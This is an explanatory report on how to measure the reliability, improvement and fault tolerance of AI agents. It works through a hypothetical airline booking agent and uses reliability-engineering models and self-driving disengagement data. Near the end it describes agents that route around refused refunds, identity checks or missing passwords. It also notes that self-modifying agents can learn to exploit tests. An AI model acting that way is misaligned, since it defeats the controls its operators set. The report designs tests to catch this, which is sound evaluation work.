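By the rule of three, an agent with no failures in n runs probably has a failure rate below 3/n. An airline whose agent has handled 100 bookings correctly can claim a failure rate below about 3%, which still allows up to 30 bad bookings in every 1,000.

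Each failure increases the number of runs needed to support the same claim of 99.9%, to about 4,740 with one failure and about 6,300 with two. The tester should therefore decide beforehand how many runs to do and how many failures to accept. Someone who repeats a 299-run test until the agent passes, then reports only the last attempt, has shown very little about the agent's reliability.

Good agents can also fail this test. An agent that averages one failure in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of failing the 2,995-run test, and even one that averages one failure in 10,000 runs has a 26% chance. A developer who wants to be confident of passing needs an agent with a failure rate well below the claimed one, or a longer test that allows some failures.

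A reliability claim covers only the model, scaffold and conditions tested. Zero complaints from ordinary use mean little unless the airline knows how many bookings the agent handled and how many customers would have noticed an error. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely include how much the system was used.

### Many runs of the same task

The formula requires the 3,000 runs to be independent, so running 30 tasks 100 times each doesn't work. An agent usually gets the same result every time it runs the same task, so most of the repeats add little new information.

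In the extreme case, the result of each task's first run determines the results of the other 99. The 3,000 runs across 30 tasks then contain only as much information as 30 runs, and 30 successes support a reliability of about 90%, rather than the 99.9% that 3,000 independent successes would support.

Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple correction:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

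where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how similar the runs of one task are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 100 runs of each task and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 59, enough to claim a reliability of about 95%.

Tasks can also resemble each other. METR's 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, so if an agent passed all eight attempts at every task, its 1,840 successes would not all be independent evidence of reliability.

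| What counts as independent | Number | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 1,840 | 0.16% |
| Every task | 230 | 1.3% |
| Every family | 80 | 3.7% |

The same perfect score would support 99.8% reliability on the first reading and only about 96% on the last. The right figure depends on how similar the tasks in a family are, which the tester can't estimate from a perfect score because there are no failures to check for clustering. The tester has to estimate the similarity from other agents or harder tasks and assume that it is about the same for this agent on these tasks.

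Repeating a task is still useful for measuring how consistently an agent does it. But to support a general claim about reliability, a tester who can afford 3,000 runs should use them on 3,000 different bookings, drawn at random from the kind the airline receives.

### Why testing can't prove very high reliability

Some systems need reliability far above 99.9%. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Ricky Butler and George Finelli, 1993) considers software such as aircraft controls, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 computers more than 340 years.

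Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical shortcut makes the required testing practical. Models that predict future reliability from past repairs still need too much testing. Combining several separately written programs works only if they fail independently, and showing that they do so at this level of reliability would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). For someone who starts with almost no knowledge of a system, a long period without failure gives only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. With so little prior knowledge, a booking agent that has handled 1,000 requests correctly would have about a 50% chance of handling the next 1,000 without a mistake. To be confident about a much longer period,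 people need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works or experience with similar ones.

Agents avoid part of this problem because they can work in parallel. Showing that an agent fails in fewer than one booking in a million takes about three million bookings without a failure. At five minutes each, 1,000 copies could do them in under 11 days. It is harder to find three million bookings as varied as real ones and to check them all. If the checking program can't recognise a certain kind of error, more runs won't reveal it. The model may also be out of date soon after the airline collects enough evidence about it.

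Even the more modest reliability levels are difficult to measure on long tasks. METR does not report horizons at 99% reliability, partly because the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people on them. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 reasonably independent tasks to tell a Weibull curve from a logistic one on easy tasks, where agents almost never fail.

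Adding a second agent to check the first probably does not get round these numbers if both use the same model, because they are unlikely to fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If each agent misses one error in 1,000, both will miss only one in a million if their failures are independent. But if the checker misses half of the first agent's errors, one booking in 2,000 still goes wrong. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to separately written programs, and it is stronger here because the two agents share a model.

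An airline can depend less on the agent's reliability to prevent the worst outcomes. A rule in its payment system that blocks any refund above $1,000 works no matter how the agent behaves, and an engineer can check a few lines of ordinary code much more thoroughly than anyone can test a language model. The airline then needs test runs only for the mistakes that the rule still allows, which cost less and are usually more common.

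## How can one tell whether agents are becoming more reliable?

An airline that corrects its booking agent's mistakes after launch will want to know whether the agent is failing less often. Engineers call such a decline in the failure rate reliability growth, and they have had formulas for it since the 1960s. The formulas require a record of each failure and of how much work the system did, and such records are rare for AI agents. Most evidence about progress instead compares successive models on a fixed set of tasks. These comparisons show that time horizons have grown quickly, while overall reliability in the Princeton experiments rose only slightly over 24 months. Neither result shows whether an agent's customers are encountering fewer failures. The closest real example is self-driving cars, where two years of records were enough to show improvement at some companies but not at the one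 that drove the most.

### Duane's straight line

Engineers usually improve a new machine by running it until it fails, finding the cause, changing the design and running it again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on the testing of US defence systems, explains that the early rounds tend to help most because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first.

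Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, found that several very different machines improved at similar rates during development. When the average running time per failure so far is plotted against the total running time on logarithmic axes, the points tend to fall along a straight line. The slope measures how well the repairs are going. At a slope of 0.5, for example, the average doubles whenever the total running time quadruples. According to NIST's *Duane plots*, nearly all improvement programmes have slopes between 0.3, which is barely effective, and 0.6, which is close to the best engineers achieve.

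In 1974, Larry Crow turned Duane's line into a statistical model, which became the standard one in US defence testing. The expected number of failures by time t is

N(t) = λt^β,

and the failure rate at time t is

λβt^(β−1) = β × N(t)/t.

The rate falls over time if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. Duane's slope is 1 − β. The formula for the rate has the same form as the Weibull hazard, but the Weibull hazard describes the wait for a unit's first failure, while Crow's rate describes the repeated failures of a system that engineers keep repairing.

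### Sixty failures in a thousand hours

Imagine that a booking agent fails 20 times in its first 100 task-hours, meaning hours spent working on requests, and 60 times by 1,000 task-hours. Its developers correct faults as they find them. Crow's model gives

β = log(60/20) / log(1,000/100) = 0.48,

so the current rate is 0.48 × 60/1,000, or about 0.029 failures per hour. That is half the average of 0.06 for the whole period, because the average includes early failures whose causes the developers have since removed. An airline that relied on the average would expect 60 failures in the next 1,000 hours. Under Crow's model, it should expect about 29 if the developers stop making changes and about 24 if they carry on as before.

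The improvement in this example is too large to be luck. At a constant rate, only about six of the 60 failures would have come in the first 100 hours, instead of 20. The size of the improvement is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for β of roughly 0.34 to 0.65, which puts the current rate between about 0.02 and 0.04 failures per hour. These figures assume that total failures follow the power law. The airline would need to know when each failure happened to test that assumption, because a power law can pass through any two totals.

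### What the software models assume about repairs

Crow's model treats improvement as smooth and does not describe individual repairs. The best-known software reliability models do describe them, and differ mainly in how much a repair is assumed to improve reliability.

Jelinski and Moranda (1972) assumed that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, N, each equally likely to cause a failure, and that every repair removes exactly one. After i repairs, the failure rate is therefore φ(N − i), where φ is the rate each fault contributes. The rate falls by φ with each repair and reaches zero when no faults remain.

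Goel and Okumoto (1979) also assumed instant and perfect repairs, as Availability Digest's *software reliability* explains, but treated the number of failures as random. The expected number by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the expected total over all time and b is the rate at which each fault is found. They also proposed a version of Jelinski and Moranda's model with imperfect repairs, which Tian (2023) lists among such models in *Software Reliability and Safety*. It multiplies i, the number of repairs, by p, the share that work, so if only half work, 60 repairs remove 30 faults.

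Musa and Okumoto (1984) assumed that some faults cause far more failures than others. Developers find the worst ones first, so each repair helps less than the one before. The expected number of failures by time t is (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt), where λ₀ is the initial failure rate and θ sets how quickly the rate falls with each failure. This total grows without limit, but more and more slowly. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, note that the model allows for repairs that don't fully work but requires customers to keep using the software in the same way.

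A forecast depends heavily on these assumptions. All three curves below pass through 20 failures at 100 hours and 60 at 1,000 hours.

| Model | Current failures per hour | Failures expected in the next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and Okumoto | 0.005 | 1 |
| Musa and Okumoto | 0.020 | 14 |
| Crow | 0.029 | 24 |

Jelinski and Moranda's model gives almost the same answer as Goel and Okumoto's, with about 61 faults at the start and one left. More detailed records would help, but only partly. For the second half of the 1,000 hours, the three models in the table predict 7, 14 and 17 failures. A count of 16 would be strong evidence against the model that predicts 7, but would not distinguish between the other two.

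Perfect repair is an implausible assumption for an AI agent. If a developer adds an instruction to check the fare rules before every refund, the agent may start checking them before seat changes too, and run out of time. Fixes to ordinary software also sometimes introduce new faults. This is the main reason the National Research Council sees at best limited use for these models in predicting the reliability of software under development.

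### Two forecasts that worked

The National Research Council is almost as sceptical about reliability growth models for hardware. It accepts them for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. But it does not support forecasting with them unless they have been thoroughly validated, and it expects such validation to show that they can't predict reliability beyond the very near future.

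Musa and Ackerman describe a much more accurate forecast. Dennis Christenson of AT&T used Musa and Okumoto's model to predict how many new problems customers would report with electronic telephone switches. The value of θ barely changed from release to release, so Christenson took it from experience and estimated only λ₀, using the first 13 weeks of trial use. For one release, the predicted failure rate was never more than 13% above the actual rate over two years. For the next release, it was 5% too high after one year.

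The switches were unusually easy to predict because they ran around the clock, so AT&T knew their exposure, and because each release was a modified version of the last. An airline that swaps its agent's model for a different one has no such reason to expect θ to stay the same.

The other case is an accelerated test, in which engineers at Hewlett-Packard tested the built-in software of a computer terminal much harder than any customer would, trying to make it fail. They compared the failure rate in the laboratory with the rate among customers and found an acceleration factor of about 48,000. They applied this factor to the test results for a second terminal and predicted that 1.41% would fail per year. The observed figure was 1.58%.

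Stress tests of AI agents still lack this kind of check. The factor is thousands of times larger than R. A. Evans would have accepted, but the engineers had measured it on a similar product instead of deriving it from a formula. Still, this is only one success, and the engineers had to infer the first terminal's failures in use from the dates on which customers received revised software.

### Self-driving cars in California

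California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode because its system gives a warning or the safety driver takes over. The companies must also report how far each car drives each month. Since December 2017, the reports have given the exact date of each disengagement, so researchers can fit growth models to the data. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a public collection that includes a cleaned version of the data.

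Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied the first two years of these records for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They modelled each car's expected disengagements on a given day as

baseline rate × thousands of miles driven that day.

Any trend in the baseline rate is therefore a change in disengagements per mile. Under the best-fitting simple growth model for each company, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per 1,000 miles, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. No single growth model was best for all four companies. For every company except Zoox, a flexible curve with no assumed shape fitted better than any of the growth models.

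Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model, which uses only each company's monthly totals and assumes that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. The confidence intervals in the table are derived from their estimates.

| Company | Events | Miles | Events per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% confidence interval | Overdispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
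| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% | 1.12 |

Overdispersion measures how much more the monthly counts vary than they would if disengagements happened independently at the modelled rate. A value of 1 means no extra variation. Waymo's value of 2.03 means the variance was about twice as large as expected, perhaps because a change of routes produced several disengagements in the same month. Clustered events provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so the standard error must be multiplied by the square root of the overdispersion.

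For Waymo, this correction raises the standard error of the monthly slope from 0.011 to 0.016. The slope is −0.021, so it goes from 1.9 standard errors below zero to 1.3. The apparent improvement was already borderline, and the correction makes it indistinguishable from no change. Waymo may still have improved, since the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the rate over the two years to a rise of about a quarter. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest response is to keep monitoring instead of reporting progress.

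The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the correction, but Pony AI's is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues note that in roughly the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. The very high starting rate therefore depends on those two cars, and some of the later fall may have come from adding other cars and driving on other roads.

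The disengagement rate also depends on the safety driver. If drivers trust the car more and take over less readily, the rate falls even though the car drives as before. A dangerous manoeuvre that the driver doesn't notice is never recorded. An airline that counted how often supervisors took over from its booking agent would have the same problem, because it couldn't tell whether a drop in the count meant that the agent had improved or that supervisors had relaxed.

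### When the repair is a new model

Reliability growth models generally assume that nothing changes between tests except the repairs. Some changes to an agent fit this assumption, such as adding a missing rule to its instructions or making the scaffold retry a failed search. Replacing the underlying model does not, because it can change how the agent handles every request, including the ones it used to get right.

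According to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, Crow's model is meant to track reliability within one phase of testing, not across phases. An airline could therefore start a new curve whenever it changes the agent's underlying model, and count smaller corrections as repairs along that curve. But a good agent may not fail often enough to show a trend before the next model arrives. With only 20 failures and no real improvement, the estimate of β could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.6, so the agent might appear to be improving quickly or getting much worse.

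Pan and colleagues recommend treating each update as a repair with its own version number and comparing the failure rates before and after it. Such comparisons need more data than one might expect. If the old version fails 30 times in 1,000 task-hours and the new one 18 times, the observed rate is 40% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 67% fall to an 8% rise. With as much overdispersion as Waymo's, the interval widens to run from a 74% fall to a 38% rise.

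A comparison of two periods also mixes the effect of the update with the effects of everything else that changed. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat, where its reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults. Adding new functions or changing another system it depends on can have the same effect. For the booking agent, a new date format in the airline's database could lower measured reliability even if the update improved the model.

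Because the agent is software, the airline can avoid this problem by keeping both versions running and assigning each new request to one of them at random, so that both face similar customers and outages. Hardware engineers rarely have this option. The airline can also run both versions on copies of old requests in a simulated airline, which puts no customers at risk and makes it easier to spot failures that only the new version has. To learn whether tolerance has improved, it can repeat the comparison with the same tool faults added for both versions.

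Even a single fix is harder to check in an agent than in ordinary software. The National Research Council describes software failures as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. A programmer can then test a fix by rerunning the input that failed. But a booking agent that fails on a certain request one time in five has an 11% chance of passing ten reruns in a row even if the fix did nothing. It takes 14 successful reruns to bring that chance below 5%.

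Some agents also change without a new release, because they keep notes from earlier work or adjust their own instructions. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change a system makes to itself as another repair and test it separately. They warn that a higher score after such a change may only mean that the system has learned to exploit the test.

### When customers ask for more

Customers who trust an agent give it harder work. The failure rate can then rise while the agent improves, as in this invented example.

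| | January: share of requests | January: failure rate | June: share of requests | June: failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple date changes | 95% | 1% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Refunds involving several airlines | 5% | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| All requests | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 2.8% |

The agent got much better at both kinds of request, but its overall failure rate rose by 40% because difficult refunds made up four times as large a share of its requests as before. A manager who saw only the bottom row might go back to the old version.

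John Musa addressed this problem with the operational profile, a list of the ways people use a program and how often each occurs. Testers draw their cases in the same proportions, so the failure rate in testing should match the rate in use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how to build a profile and use it to decide which functions deserve the most development work.

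With a profile, the airline can calculate two failure rates, either of which would be misleading alone. Applying June's results to January's mix of requests gives a rate of 1.1%, down from 2.0%, which shows that the agent improved. June's own mix gives 2.8%, which is the rate customers actually experienced and determines how many staff the airline needs to correct mistakes.

Testers sometimes save time by departing from the profile and leaving out repetitive cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new, a practice Musa and Ackerman call testing compression. In one project, this made failures twice as frequent in testing as they would be in use, so the testers had to halve the measured failure rate.

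The profile works less well for agents than for telephone switches because a switch handles a limited set of operations, while a customer can ask a booking agent for almost anything in almost any words. The requests within a category may also get harder without changing the category's share of the total. For example, customers may start sending the agent refunds with four airlines instead of two, which still count as "refunds involving several airlines." The airline can watch for this by having people rate the difficulty of a random sample of requests each month without seeing how the agent did. It can also run every version of the agent on a fixed set of old requests, although developers may eventually tune the agent to that set.

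### What the record would have to hold

Reliability engineers keep track of repairs with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, known as FRACAS. For an agent, Pan and colleagues want each record to connect a failure to the configuration and the amount of work behind it. The most important entries for the booking agent would be these:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, scaffold, instructions and stored notes as of 3 June | Shows which system failed |
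| Exposure | 41,000 requests and 620,000 tool calls in June, by type of request | Turns a count into a rate |
| Failure | Booked the wrong date after a search timed out | Allows a count by cause |
| Severity | The customer missed a flight | Separates serious failures from minor ones |
| Corrective action | On 9 June, the scaffold began repeating timed-out searches | Marks where the rate should change |

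Exposure was once difficult to collect, and Musa and Ackerman suggested building usage meters into products and asking customers to send the readings. An agent's scaffold already handles every tool call, so it can count them with almost no overhead.

The airline also has to decide how to count repeated failures from the same fault. Musa and Ackerman's models don't count a second failure from a fault that developers know about but haven't yet repaired. This is reasonable for measuring how fast developers find faults, but the second failure is just as bad for the customer who experiences it. A good record includes every failure and labels those with the same cause, so that the airline can calculate the failure rate with and without repeats.

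Public records are far from enough to show whether agents are becoming more reliable. Pan and colleagues mention a registry of agent incidents that can help developers find similar cases, but it can't provide failure rates because it doesn't record how much the agents were used.

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) uses 154,906 readings from six agents in service over 15 days. But the readings track a health score that combines 20 signals, such as response times and the consistency of the agents' output. Performance also got worse in only two episodes during that period, which is too few to estimate a trend despite the large number of readings.

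Companies have little reason to publish their agents' failures, especially if competitors don't. The figures for self-driving cars exist because California made reporting a condition of testing on its roads. A similar rule for agents could require monthly failure totals by version, type of task and severity, which would reveal nothing about individual customers.

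## Is tolerance of changed conditions the same as autonomy?

Tolerance of changed conditions is not the same as autonomy. Monthly failure totals could show how reliable a booking agent is, but neither they nor a tolerance score would show how autonomous it is, because a person might have approved every change it made. Tolerance matters for autonomy because it affects how long people can safely leave an agent alone. But an airline can give an agent more or less freedom without affecting its tolerance, and an agent can be very tolerant while doing very simple work. Tolerance is therefore more useful as one of several measurements than as a measure of autonomy by itself.

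### Scales that include the surroundings

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

The closest precedent for a tolerance measure is a NIST framework for robots and drones. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, describe three axes, which would apply to the booking agent like this:

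| Axis | What raises the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | More subtasks, tighter limits, more knowledge needed | Refunding a ticket that combines three airlines |
| Environmental complexity | Fewer workable choices, faster and less regular changes | A database that changes its date format without notice |
| Human independence | Less planning and intervention by people | No supervisor approves the refund |

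One of the environmental measures is very close to tolerance. It assesses how well a system detects and handles changes around it with minimal effect on its mission.

Another is the solution ratio, the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number that would work. The ratio is 1 in an open field, where every direction works, and 10 if only one direction in ten works. As a scale of stress for agents, it would miss many perturbations. For example, if one flight in ten suits the customer, changing the date format leaves the ratio at 10, even though the agent may fail only with the new format.

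The best-known autonomy scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 4 and 5, no human has to be ready to take over. According to a summary chart from SAE International (2021), the difference between the two is that Level 4 features work only under limited conditions, while Level 5 features work under all conditions. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) lists geography, traffic, speed and type of road among the possible limits.

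### Scales that grade human involvement

Researchers who study AI agents have mostly looked at the people around the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
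| 1 | Operator | A clerk makes the booking and asks the agent to look up flights |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent makes the booking but asks the clerk for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the clerk only when it is stuck or needs an action signed off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the clerk can only watch or switch it off |

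Under this definition, a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator can have a lot if it runs unattended in the background.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score an agent's code without running it. Three of the researchers graded ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. An application scored higher for impact if it could run any code and reach both the internet and the computer it ran on. It scored higher for lack of oversight if it never consulted its user, which was true of seven of the ten. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the graders' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 on what actions an application could take. This method is safe and takes few resources, but it can't detect tolerance of changed conditions.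 An agent that breaks whenever a date format changes could get the same score as one that keeps working.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of real use. It measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and at least 45 minutes by January 2026.

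Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Tool faults would also distort it, since the web agent that repeated one useless action 92 times would have had a longer turn than an agent that solved the problem on the second try.

### The case for tolerance

An agent that needs a person's help whenever conditions change can't work alone, even if its developers intended it to and its users permit it. Suppose an airline's booking agent makes 15 tool calls per booking and 2% of calls fail. About 26% of bookings then meet at least one fault. If the agent can't recover and a person spends five minutes fixing each of those bookings, 1,000 bookings take up about 22 hours of staff time. If the agent recovers from 95% of faults, a person has to fix only about 15 of the 1,000 bookings. That takes an hour and a quarter, so the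 airline can leave the agent to work alone.

The NIST framework supports this link. It measures human independence partly by the share of a mission during which people have to intervene. Huang and colleagues connect this measure to "neglect tolerance", which is how long a robot can work acceptably while its operator ignores it.

A tolerance test also checks performance, which several of the other scales do not. The driving levels depend on the roles designers intend for the driver and the system. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road still counts as the driver. Similarly, a company could design an agent for Level 5 on Feng's scale and find that it fails as soon as a website changes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which usually keep the surroundings fixed.

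According to AVSC, an industry group for automated vehicles, testing by outsiders cannot identify all the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself, so the manufacturer has to describe them. Similarly, testing can disprove the claim that an agent works with any date format, but it can't produce a complete list of the conditions in which the agent works.

These precedents also support treating tolerance as autonomy less strongly than they first seem to. In the NIST framework, "autonomy level" refers only to human independence, and the other two axes provide context. The working group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". The driving levels are likewise based mainly on the human's role. A feature that helps a driver steer and brake on any road in any weather is still Level 2, while a driverless shuttle confined to one campus can be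 Level 4.

### Tolerant agents with little autonomy

A script that follows one rule and makes no decisions of its own can still be very tolerant of faults. For example, a script could move passengers from a cancelled flight to the next flight with free seats, using 30 database calls and repeating each failed call up to five times. If faults are independent, it finishes at least 95% of its runs as long as no more than about 35% of calls fail.

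Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to make a similar point. The machine needs no help during a wash, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its task is so simple.

A defender of the tolerance measure could reply that testers should compare agents only on the same tasks. The script can't hold a conversation with a customer, so it would fail an ordinary booking test before testers applied any stress. This reply answers the objection for comparisons within one set of tasks. A tolerance figure is therefore of little use unless testers also report the tasks.

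On the cancelled flights, the script is as autonomous as a language model if autonomy means finishing a task without human help. But it has almost no autonomy if the word means deciding what to do and how to do it, which is closer to Anthropic's usage.

An agent can also appear tolerant by handing more work to people as the stress rises, so handovers need their own limit. Some requests for help reduce autonomy more than others. On the NIST scale, a robot that finds the right person and negotiates with them scores higher for independence than one that only asks its operator for approval.

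Rabanser and colleagues instead recommend requiring more reliability of agents that have more autonomy. Programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that make mistakes, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. When a customer service agent issues a refund by itself, no one checks for errors first. The recommendation makes sense only if autonomy and reliability are separate quantities.

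Treating tolerance as autonomy would also make an agent count as more autonomous where people supervise it more closely. Suppose an agent's failure rate rises from 2% with no tool faults to 9% when 30% of calls fail. An airline whose staff check every booking might accept a failure rate of 10%, so by its standard the agent tolerates a fault rate of at least 30%. An airline with no one checking might accept only 1%, which the agent exceeds even without faults, so by that standard it has no tolerance. A tester could avoid this discrepancy by using the same limit everywhere, but that limit would be wrong for many of the businesses using the agent.

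### People decide how much freedom an agent has

One setting in AutoGen determines whether an agent consults a person after every step or never. Changing it moves the agent from the lowest score for human involvement to the highest on Cihon and colleagues' scale. The change does not affect the model or its ability to recover from faults.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) base a scheme for companies on this distinction. They give each agent one rating for what it can do and another for what the company allows it to do. The agent's capability limits how much freedom it can be given, but the company may choose to give it less. They compare this to an employee who is able to do a task but still needs approval for it.

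Anthropic's records show that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. New users turn on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who have used it about 750 times. The longest turns also grew steadily, without the jumps at new model releases that would be likely if better models were the only cause.

Human involvement is hard to reduce to one number. In the same records, experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, but they approve fewer individual actions. Whether they seem to supervise more or less than newer users therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts interruptions or approvals.

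A more modest version of the proposal avoids these objections: tolerance could measure how ready an agent is for autonomy, and people would decide how much it gets. Zheng and colleagues base their capability levels on reasoning, planning and tool use. An agent could therefore reach a high level and still fail when a tool changes, which a tolerance test would detect.

### Obstacles that should stop an agent

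Getting past an obstacle is not always good. An agent should retry a flight search that times out, but if the payment system refuses a refund because the agent lacks permission, the agent should not look for another way to send the money. Both can appear as errors that keep the agent from finishing, and a test that rewards only finished tasks would reward getting past either one.

Feng and colleagues describe a Level 5 agent as one that, when blocked, either keeps trying solutions until one works or changes its approach to avoid the blocker. This behavior is useful when a website is down but unsafe when the blocker is a security check. Rabanser and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took actions that their instructions or safeguards were supposed to prevent.

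Strictly, a refused permission is not a perturbation at all, because it means the agent can no longer finish the task within the rules. Tests for such cases therefore need the opposite scoring:

| What the agent meets | Correct response | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A search times out | Try again or use another permitted search | Giving up, or inventing a result |
| The system refuses a refund | Leave the refund to someone with authority | Sending the money another way |
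| A customer fails the identity check | Keep the booking closed | Opening it with details from elsewhere |
| A login page asks for a password the agent was not given | Ask for access or do without it | Guessing the password or searching for one |

The choice of scoring can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a test has 90 ordinary faults and ten refusals. A pushy agent gets past all 100. A careful agent recovers from 85 of the faults and respects all ten refusals. If every finished task counts as a success, the pushy agent wins 100 to 85. The correct scoring counts a refusal as a success only when the agent respects it, so the careful agent wins 95 to 90.

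Even then, an agent that ignored every refusal it met could score 90 out of 100, which looks good. Ignored refusals therefore need a separate result and a much stricter limit, like other serious violations.

An agent could also pass every refusal test by stopping at the first sign of trouble. To prevent this, a tester could use matched pairs of runs. In one run, the refund system returns an error saying it is temporarily unavailable, and in the other, an error saying the agent is not authorised. The agent gets credit only if it responds correctly in both, so an agent that always pushes on or always stops would score zero.

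Some messages are ambiguous. "Request denied" might mean that a login has expired or that a manager has blocked the refund. Asking a person is then a correct response, even if the cause turns out to be harmless. The tester should also repeat the refusals at each stress level, because an agent that respects them when everything else works may not do so after ten failed searches.

Measures based on turn length have the same flaw as a test that counts only finished tasks. In Anthropic's sample, 12% of Claude's stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Each of these stops ends a turn, so an agent that went ahead without asking would look more autonomous.

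### Several measurements side by side

The alternative is to report tolerance alongside task difficulty and the amount of human involvement. Huang and colleagues favour keeping such measurements separate. They allow for averaging their three axes into a single index, but consider that index probably too simple to describe what a system can do. On their scale, an ant and a military robot could have the same level of human independence even though their missions and surroundings are completely different.

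Human involvement can be measured under stress too. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" in which an agent first attempts its tasks alone. If it does not reach a set success rate, a user helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, and later by giving advice and sharing the work. The evaluation measures the least help the agent needs to reach that rate.

This measures something slightly different from their definition of autonomy, which concerns how developers designed the agent. An unreliable agent designed to run unattended would be Level 5 under that definition but could need Level 2 help to pass. The difference is useful here because an airline wants to know both how an agent was designed to run and how much help it needs.

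A tester could repeat the assisted evaluation at several stress levels. In this invented example, two agents can ask for help at any time, and both get at least 95% of bookings right at every level.

| Share of tool calls failing | Agent C: bookings that need a person | Agent D: bookings that need a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 22% |
| 20% | 8% | 60% |

With a 5% limit on failures, both agents tolerate a fault rate of at least 20%. But at that rate the airline's staff would have to help with 60% of Agent D's bookings and only 8% of Agent C's.

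With 100 tasks, four stress levels and five levels of help, such a test could take 2,000 runs before any repeats. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level of help where the developer expects the agent to pass, then trying one level more or less, which would cut the number of runs considerably.

The measurements also overlap. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a mission can't be fully separated from the place where it happens. For the booking agent, a vague request could count as a harder task or as a change in conditions, so testers need to decide which before they begin. It still makes sense to report difficulty and tolerance separately, because Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic relation between robustness and task difficulty.

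*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten measurements into one index. It measures autonomy, one of the ten, as the number of actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a cap. The agent's success when websites and data formats change is part of a separate measurement, of tool use. The index is a geometric mean, which penalises an agent for being very weak in one area.

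A loss of tolerance would barely change the index, however. Success under changed conditions is one of three factors in one of the ten measurements. If an agent's success under changed conditions fell by half, an airline would notice immediately, but with equal weights, no rescaling and no other changes, the agent's overall score would fall by only about 2%.

Separate results for the booking agent might show that it handled domestic changes and refunds, stayed within a 5% failure limit until 20% of tool calls failed, and needed a person for 8% of bookings at that tool failure rate. They might also show that it respected all 300 refusals it met, which would support a claim that it ignores fewer than about 1% of refusals.

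### What each measure is good for

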